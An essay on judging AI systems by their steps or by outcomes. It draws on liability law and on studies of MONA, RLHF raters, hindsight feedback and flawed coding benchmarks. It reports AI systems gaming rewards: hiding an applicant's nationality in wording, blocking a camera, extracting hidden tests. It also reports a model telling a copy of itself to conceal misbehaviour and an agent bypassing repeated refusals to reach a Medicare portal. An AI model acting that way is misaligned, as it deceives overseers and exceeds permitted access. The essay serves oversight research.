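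But a plaintiff has a reason to name the precaution that most damages the defendant's case, whereas the programmer's two options come from the same system and may share its faults. If A and B both write customers' card numbers to an unprotected file, comparing them does not train the system to stop doing so. The better of two changes can also do more harm than good. Suppose each is worth 30 to the shop, and the expected harm is 80 from A and 50 from B. B is better than A, but the shop would do best to make neither change. To decide whether B should go live, the programmer still has to estimate its expected harm. Comparison therefore saves more effort in training a system than in deciding whether to release its work.

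### Judging the steps

Predicting harm is hardest when the effects lie years away. Ought's 2022 essay points out that many of the tasks people most want help with, such as policy decisions and forecasts of the long-term consequences of vaccines, have no results that anyone can observe in time. Developers can readily observe whether a system keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation, so if they can train systems only on results, AI will get better at persuasion sooner than at policy.

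The alternative is to judge whether each step is sensible. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had flown one before, because it followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood parts. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help her can check whether each study she finds was a randomised trial with subjects like her, without waiting ten years to see how she feels.

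The judge then needs to know what a sound step looks like and that sound steps add up to a sound whole. According to Ought, the fundamental problem for this approach is breaking a long task into short tasks that make sense separately. Somebody has to know how to break the task up correctly, which is much like knowing optimal care.

One reader replied in the comments that complicated processes may not be easier to understand than outcomes. If developers have optimised a system for a particular result in a particular environment, people can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable handwritten program several thousand lines long. It is probably also easier to automatically generate inputs that break the optimised system, and so to guard against them. Limited human supervision might then do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better.

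This argument is persuasive for the payment software, where the outcome is easy to state and known within a month. It also raises a reasonable concern about long processes. If each of a thousand steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fault that the judge misses, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. But a better specification does little for a thirty-year forecast, because nobody can compare the forecast with the result in time to use the comparison for training.

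Another commenter on Ought's post doubted that developers would keep judging steps even if it worked, because real products would put them under strong pressure to optimise the whole system for the final measure. Ought concedes much of this, noting that in image recognition and language processing, systems built from meaningful parts lost out to systems trained end to end. A further comment gave developers a selfish reason to resist the pressure, since a system optimised only for results may behave badly in new conditions.

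### Steps and answers in mathematics

School mathematics is convenient for comparing the two kinds of judgement, because people can mark the steps of a solution and a computer can check the answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on grade-school problems. Outcome feedback depended only on whether the model's final number was right. Process feedback came from solutions that people had written, or from people who marked the first serious mistake in the model's own solutions.

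Models trained on final answers and models trained to imitate human solutions had similar error rates on the problems, 23.5% and 22.3%. Adding a reward model, a second model that scores solutions and picks the best, lowered the rates to 16.6% and 14.8%.

The reasoning differed much more. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a wrong step was at best 12.4% for methods trained directly on final answers, and 3.8% for the best process-based method. A judge who looks only at answers would pass all of these solutions, much as a careless driver who hits no one owes nothing under strict liability. The figures are rough, since the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both markers had to find a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

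Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more with people's marks on the steps than with whether the answers were correct. Training a language model with it cut the share of flawed solutions to 5.5%. So feedback on results can sometimes improve the process unintentionally, though the researchers thought this might be specific to their set of problems.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more human labels, covering about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They then used each reward model to pick the most promising of many solutions to each problem, and checked whether that solution's answer was correct. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat the one trained on answers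 however many solutions they chose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the model trained on answers.

Lightman and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a marked step shows where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. They think Uesato and colleagues found similar error rates because that study collected too few step labels for the advantage to appear. In a smaller experiment that used a large model instead of human markers and compared both methods on identical sets of solutions, judging steps again did better than judging final answers.

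Neither study tests the case Ought cares about most, in which people must judge before the result is known. Uesato and colleagues gave their markers a complete reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the final answer to help them resolve misunderstandings. The marking was efficient because people were shown solutions that looked convincing but ended in the wrong answer, and choosing those solutions also required somebody to know the right one. Nobody can give that help to someone marking a thirty-year forecast.

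Marking the steps also doesn't stop a system from aiming at the result. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards for the final result still reinforce the earlier steps. The system therefore learns steps that look good to the marker and lead to a high final score, by whatever means.

### Three tests of MONA

Their method, MONA, leaves later rewards out of each step's score. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, each with a way to cheat that took more than one step.

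| Setting | Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests, and poor code that passes them | Better code by the measure of independent tests |
| Loans | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hides the nationality in the wording | Decides about as well as is possible without the nationality |
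| Camera | Push one box into a hole that a camera watches | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the first setting, another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. A system could therefore get full marks for ten trivial tests and then be rewarded for passing them. Under ordinary training, the measured score rose while the code got worse. The MONA system had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

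For the loans, the researchers invented data in which the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The ordinary system hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were better than they could have been without knowing the nationality. In one example, it described the same income and expenses more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that description. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary system's performance fell sharply, while MONA's stayed the same.

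In the two language-model settings, the same judges gave both methods the same scores. MONA did better, even though its overseer knew no more, because it gave the system no reason to use an early step to set up a later reward. This matters for the informational burden because the overseer never had to discover the cheating.

The overseer's predictions can also be poor. In the camera experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated perfect approval scores from a system that behaved as intended, then added random errors. More accurate scores gave better behaviour, but even with large errors they could find a setting in which the system did the task and left the camera alone. With noisier scores, however, they had to let the system plan further ahead, which generally makes cheating more likely. Because the errors were random, the system also couldn't learn to exploit them as it might exploit an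 overseer who always makes the same mistake.

Approval fails in a different way when it depends on results. In one version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and the rewritten application earned whatever reward the copy's decision received. This replaced a guess about usefulness with a measurement, but the system soon learned to cheat again by wording its text so that the copy would decide by nationality.

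Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of approving a step from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves a step only if it would help her. This is very restrictive, so the judges in their experiments instead predicted how useful a step would be if the system carried on. A less safe option is for the overseer to leave the prediction to a better-informed source, such as a prediction market. In the least safe, she lets the system finish and rewards each step by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer loses protection as she relies more on consequences to avoid making predictions herself.

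Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a trained model as the approver in the camera setting. In the data released with the original MONA paper, the system cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. With the best of Heath's learned approvers, the system also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since his runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, against around a million in the original. A system that has barely learned to push a box hasn't had much chance to learn to cheat, so whether an imperfect learned approver is safe remains an open question.

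### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. They say such a system would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like AlphaGo's apparent blunder against Lee Sedol.

The mathematical analysis shows that the system's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. At each step, the system picks the action with the highest r + V, where r is the immediate reward and V is the overseer's approval. If V is the total later reward that a perfect player would earn, the system plays perfectly without looking ahead. If V is the total later reward that a particular expert would earn, the system does at least as well as that expert. The system can therefore outperform its overseers, but only by choosing better among positions they know how to value.

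Suppose a champion thinks he would win half the time after an ordinary move and 40% of the time after move 37, because he doesn't know how to follow it up. AlphaGo would have won 60% of the time from there. His honest approval leads the system to play the ordinary move, so it loses more often than it would have with move 37. He could consult a stronger Go program, but then he would have to trust it. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about prediction markets. Traders in the loan case might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would reward the trick without understanding it.

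In Go, an overseer who rejects strategies she can't follow clearly loses good moves, but where the measure of success is faulty, she also rejects frauds she can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system that makes money by sending out ransomware. If its developers use ordinary reinforcement learning and penalise it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward, because the overseer wouldn't see it as useful, even if she had never thought about scanners.

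Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they judged the dangers of those systems too limited to justify its drawbacks. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer check. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which may be quite small for very capable systems.

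### Raters who approve wrong answers

MONA leaves the system a reason to make a single step look good, so much depends on how easily an overseer can be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by the model was correct, and they could run it. Both groups judged the model's work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

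For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of the same task and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
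|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of the same task | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. After training, the raters in the first row judged the passages less accurately than chance. The trained model invented statistics and quotations, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. Students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before, so the raters weren't making less effort.

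Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the conference that had accepted the paper. The training had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were never given the passages, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. It is not surprising, then, that the model learned to be persuasive rather than correct.

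They repeated the version with general preferences using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without gaining accuracy. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two versions. They also found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval gives systems an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how much it happens in practice.

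The criticism seems right about the cause. But the raters did approve more wrong answers, so the results still show how easily people accept a fluent argument when they have only a few minutes. The corrected run also shows that a system may have little incentive to mislead when both it and its judge can check the facts. Judges most need to evaluate outputs at the time of approval when the task is long-range forecasting or policy advice, where neither they nor the system can check much.

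It would help the overseer to know what the system knew, and one way to find out is to train a detector on the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers trained one on a model they had deliberately taught to write flawed programs, and it separated the model's good programs from its bad ones almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, it did little better than guessing. They conclude that deliberately taught deception is a poor proxy for deception that arises on its own in training. The model may also not have known that its programs were wrong, in which case the detector had nothing to find.

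### Help for the judge

Another remedy is to give the judge an AI assistant. The assistant might criticise the output, much as a plaintiff's lawyer names a precaution the defendant didn't take, or two systems might debate opposite sides while a person decides. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the earlier results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding mistakes in code, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate helped only when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't.

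Criticism also has to be correct, or the judge must spend time checking it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points raised by the best human reviewer of each paper, 92.3% were correct. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, so about one in six or seven of their criticisms was wrong, but they raised more significant problems. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's points positively on every count, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's. Such a critic helps an overseer who can recognise its mistakes, but it may lead one who can't to reject good work.

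Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on a narrower task, deciding whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. They compared the results with careful raters' verdicts on 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker agreed with those verdicts 87.7% of the time, and ordinary paid raters 75.1%, or 80.6% when several voted. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it agreed only 60.5% of the time, and the voting raters 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the voting raters and the rest to the AI raised overall agreement to 89.3%.

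The researchers then gave the raters an AI assistant for the hard sentences. Showing them the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When the assistant also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence, the raters relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

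The same pattern appears in legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. A reviewer still has to check that the court papers meet each requirement. An assistant that cited its sources raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved them time. For one class of serious error, correct rejections rose by 33 percentage points. The task is close to ideal for AI assistance because each requirement is a specific question whose answer is somewhere in the file.

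In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content under European law had to say which legal provision it broke. The AI either recommended an answer and explained it or set out evidence for and against the possible answers, a format called evaluative AI. With both formats, people chose the correct provision more than 80% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply, though less with evaluative AI. Accuracy fell most when the AI's answer was wrong but close to correct, and the programmer should expect that kind of mistake from a system that has learned which of its mistakes she catches.

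## Measuring the effects of AI outputs

An overseer who judges code by its consequences doesn't have to find the nearly correct line. The shop can release a change to its payment software and count the customers who pay twice. But to judge the change from that count, the overseer has to decide which effects to count, how long to wait, what to compare the count with, and which change caused the double payments.

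A count of double payments leaves out customers who gave up because a new check made paying slow, and faults that expose card numbers without charging anybody. If the system lost reward only for double payments, it could avoid them by refusing every doubtful payment. An early count would also miss some faults. Most customers would notice a double payment on their next statement, but a fault in the yearly renewal of subscriptions might take a year to appear, and by then the system could have made thousands of other changes.

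If twenty changes went live in the same month, the total doesn't show how much each one contributed. Courts have the same trouble with several polluters, but the overseer, unlike a court, can switch a change on for a randomly chosen half of the customers and compare the two halves. This works only for common harms. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 payments normally go through twice, and the change raises that to 26. With 50,000 payments in each half, she should expect about 13 double payments with the change and 10 without it, a gap that chance often produces. She would need around a million payments in each half, for 260 against 200, before she could be fairly sure that the change was responsible. She also can't sensibly run this test on a change that might delete the shop's only records.

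### Showing raters the outcome first

People who rate a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation have to guess how the advice will work out, and their guess depends partly on what the chatbot has just told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings pushes a system towards making people expect too much. As a remedy, they tested showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for their rating.

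Their chatbots gave advice on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping version, a customer chose between three products of the same type, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer could learn about the features only by asking it. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the cheapest product that met it.

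Liang and colleagues calculated the customer's true utility from what the customer needed and bought. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, televisions A and C both have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B costs $1,010 and its resolution isn't specified. A customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying C, 0.77 for A and −1 for B. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and claimed it had 8K resolution.

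The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 comparisons between two conversations for each kind of advice. Most of the raters were simulated by a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer, chose what to buy and then judged which of two shops had served it better. With immediate feedback, it judged straight after the conversation, while with "partial hindsight" it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

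The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are both ways of training on comparisons, but only PPO uses a reward model.

| Training | What the simulated rater knew | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Whether the purchase met the requirement | 0.41 | 0.18 |
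| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Whether the purchase met the requirement | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since the lowest possible score is −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet they were very satisfied with the service. Anyone who compared only the satisfaction scores would have picked the worse chatbot. The improvement from hindsight is large, but 0.18 is still a modest score, since a customer who buys nothing gets 0.

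Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online, who shopped in ten scenarios with assigned requirements. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, the first chatbot's average rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility averaged −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

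The people in this study used finished chatbots, and no human ratings went into the training. To check the simulated raters, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated rater in all ten, and the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, a true rate of agreement on shops of just 75% would still produce ten matches about 6% of the time. The participants who used the chatbots also spent no money and chose from questions with prepared answers. More importantly, the researchers knew exactly which effect mattered because they had set the requirement themselves, while an overseer of a real shopping assistant would have to find out what each customer wanted.

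### What hindsight relies on

Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Even if a chatbot persuades a rater that a television has 8K resolution, the simulator's record of that television stays the same. The simulator can therefore make mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for lying. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own much weaker model, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A consistent mistake would do more damage, because if the simulator wrongly treated every television of one brand as suitable, the chatbot could earn good ratings by recommending that brand.

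The paper also shows that if raters see N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two systems can be wrong by at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible reward at each step and γ again discounts later rewards. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total value can't exceed 10, and after fifty steps the error is at most 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100, and after fifty steps the error can be as large as 60. A short wait before rating is enough only when late effects matter little, and for vaccine policy they matter a great deal.

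Raters must also see the right outcome. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and preferred the cheapest. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. By the researchers' measure, that purchase scores 0.81 because the customer overpaid by $180. But partial hindsight covers only the product bought, so the rater would have learned that A had adjustable racks and nothing about B. To measure the harm, the rater would have had to compare A with what else the customer could have bought. The researchers also tested oracle hindsight, in which the rater sees everything, but outside a simulation somebody would have to collect that information.

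### Tests that reject correct work

Coding looks like the easiest case for judging by results, because a computer can run the program and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 problems, each taken from a real fault in an open-source project. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

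*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's second review of the benchmark, which covered the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Because OpenAI chose the hardest problems, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

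In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify. One set of tests required a function named get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

Some passes were just as misleading. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which means it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, its reasoning relied on its memory of the project's release notes, which included a name that the tests required.

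OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for an automated review. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% are sound, at least one in eight of those passes came on a broken task.

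The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A test result depends on someone's earlier decision about which behaviour a correct program must show, so it isn't an observation of harm in the way a broken roof is. Making that decision correctly takes much the same knowledge as judging the program directly. Once written, the same test can be used to judge any number of programs, but any mistake in it is repeated every time, and a system that trains on the test can learn to meet the mistaken requirement.

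### Results that depend on judging conduct

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

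| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although every row uses the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. Anyone estimating what GPT-5.6 Sol could do had to decide which of its successes were legitimate. That is a finding about conduct, which an adjudicator isn't supposed to have to make under strict liability.

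METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A fall in measured harm can therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides misconduct better. METR thinks a test before release can't distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

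### Harm that came to light late

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent got round blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity for misbehaviour, and told the Australian agency 30 days after that, on 10 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the email went to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day.

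The agent reached non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The government believed the agent had also written files to an internal server, and was still investigating this and possible effects on three other public bodies. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

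Going by what is known, a court that imposed liability only for harm would have had little basis for doing so, since nobody seems to have lost money or medical privacy. The government was alarmed that the agent had bypassed repeated refusals. The incident came to light through a record of the agent's actions, not a complaint from anyone it had hurt. OpenAI's statement describes models that were trying to look up answers. If a score had depended only on whether the answer was right, the break-in would have been rewarded.

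### Could the system influence the outcome?

Seeing outcomes improved the shopping chatbots, but MONA, which rewards a system only for its present step and the overseer's approval of that step, stopped working when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues briefly discuss this apparent conflict. They classify a chatbot's flattering claims as a single-step trick, which MONA doesn't prevent. For future systems that far outperform people, they think it is safer to judge without outcomes and to deal with such tricks by other means.

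That explains why the two groups chose different methods, but their results depended on whether the system could influence the outcome the judge saw without doing the task well.

| Outcome shown | How the system could influence it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the television bought had 8K resolution (Liang and colleagues) | Only through the customer's choice | More truthful advice |
| Whether the dishwasher bought had adjustable racks (Liang and colleagues) | By leaving out a cheaper one | Missing information |
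| A frozen copy's decision on a loan (Farquhar and colleagues) | Through the wording of the application | Decisions based on nationality |
| Whether the hidden tests passed (METR) | By extracting the tests or the answer | Passes without the work |

In the television case, the chatbot could improve the outcome only by getting the customer to buy a suitable product or nothing, which is what a good adviser should do. In the loan case, the frozen copy based its decision on text the system wrote, so the system could steer the decision. The measure was also wrong in that case, because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. So hindsight helps if the outcome reflects what people want and the system can improve it only by doing what it should.

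Farquhar and colleagues' ranking of approval methods fits this account. In one of their riskier methods, the overseer finishes the task herself in a simulator and scores the step by the result. This prevents any trick that she would be very unlikely to complete, but the system can still nudge her into completing one without noticing, much as the chatbot that left out the cheaper dishwasher nudged its customer. Letting the AI system finish the task in the simulator is riskier still, although the system then gains nothing from tricks that rely on parts of the real world missing from the simulator.

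For the payment software, the overseer should therefore count double payments from the bank's records. If she counts them from a log that the software writes, the software can lower the count by changing how it writes the log. Even if she uses the bank's records, the software can lower the count by refusing doubtful payments, so she also has to count lost sales.

### Using outcomes to correct approvals

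An overseer can judge every output when the system produces it but can measure outcomes for only a few. Suppose a model estimates the harm of 10,000 changes as the system writes them, and the estimates average 3.0. The overseer follows up 200 of the changes, chosen at random, and finds an average harm of 5.0. The model's estimates for those 200 averaged 3.4, which is 1.6 too low. Adding 1.6 to the original average of 3.0 gives a corrected estimate of 4.6 for all 10,000 changes.

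The 200 follow-ups alone would give a less precise estimate. If the harm of individual changes varies with a standard deviation of 20, an average over 200 changes has a standard error of about 1.4. If the model's errors vary with a standard deviation of 8, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.6. To match that without the model, the shop would have to follow up 1,250 changes, which at half an hour each would take 625 hours instead of 100. The saving shrinks as the model's errors vary more, and disappears if they vary as much as the harm itself.

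These figures are invented. The correction applies only on average, so it doesn't identify which of the other 9,800 changes did harm. The shop could correct separately for each type of change, such as refunds or subscriptions, but each type would need its own sample.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used an automatic filter to screen for broken tasks before engineers checked them carefully. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed to check every task. Because the engineers looked only at flagged tasks, their reviews don't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed. They could have estimated that number by also reviewing a random sample of the other 445.

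Correcting the judge in this way brings outcomes back into approval, which is where MONA ran into trouble. Using the outcome of one change to adjust only the scores of later changes reduces the problem, because the system's reward for the first change then doesn't depend on that change's outcome. A system trained only on the present step would gain nothing by arranging that outcome. If faults stayed hidden during the follow-up, the judge could still learn to approve the kind of change that hides them. Farquhar and colleagues leave to future work the question of which ways of building approval work best in realistic settings.

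### How strict the first check should be

Shavell's 1983 model of liability and regulation helps in deciding how strict the check before release should be when someone will also measure harm afterwards. In a footnote, he contrasts damages with a pollution tax. The tax has to be based on a forecast of the harm, while a court sets damages after the harm has happened and so has much less to guess. An approval score is like the tax because it also relies on a forecast.

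In his numerical example, there are many parties, and an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party. A regulator who relies on a standard alone should require every party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties also face liability, the best standard depends on how likely victims are to sue and how much the parties can pay.

| Injurer's assets | Chance of a suit | Best standard alongside liability | Whom the standard affects |
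|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Parties who would cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Everybody |

With a 90% chance of a suit, nearly everyone takes more care than the standard requires because they expect to pay. When the chance is 50% and injurers have fewer assets, liability doesn't affect anybody's care, so the regulator should set the same standard as it would without liability. Shavell also shows that if victims always sued and injurers could always pay in full, the best standard would be zero.

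For an AI system in training, the chance of a suit corresponds to the share of harms that the overseer discovers and traces to the right output. Customers complain about double payments and the bank keeps records, so the shop could let changes through after a fairly light check and rely on counting the double payments afterwards. When an agent gets into someone else's files without permission, the victim has little to notice. The overseer then has to rely almost entirely on approval beforehand, for instance by blocking the agent's access to outside systems unless a person has agreed to it.

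Like a court, the overseer can't directly observe what share of harms she learns about, but she can estimate it by following up a random sample of outputs. If she follows up 10,000 outputs and finds ten harms, of which she already knew about four, she can estimate that she learns of roughly four harms in ten. With so few cases, the true share could easily be two in ten or six in ten, and the estimate leaves out any harm that the follow-up also misses.
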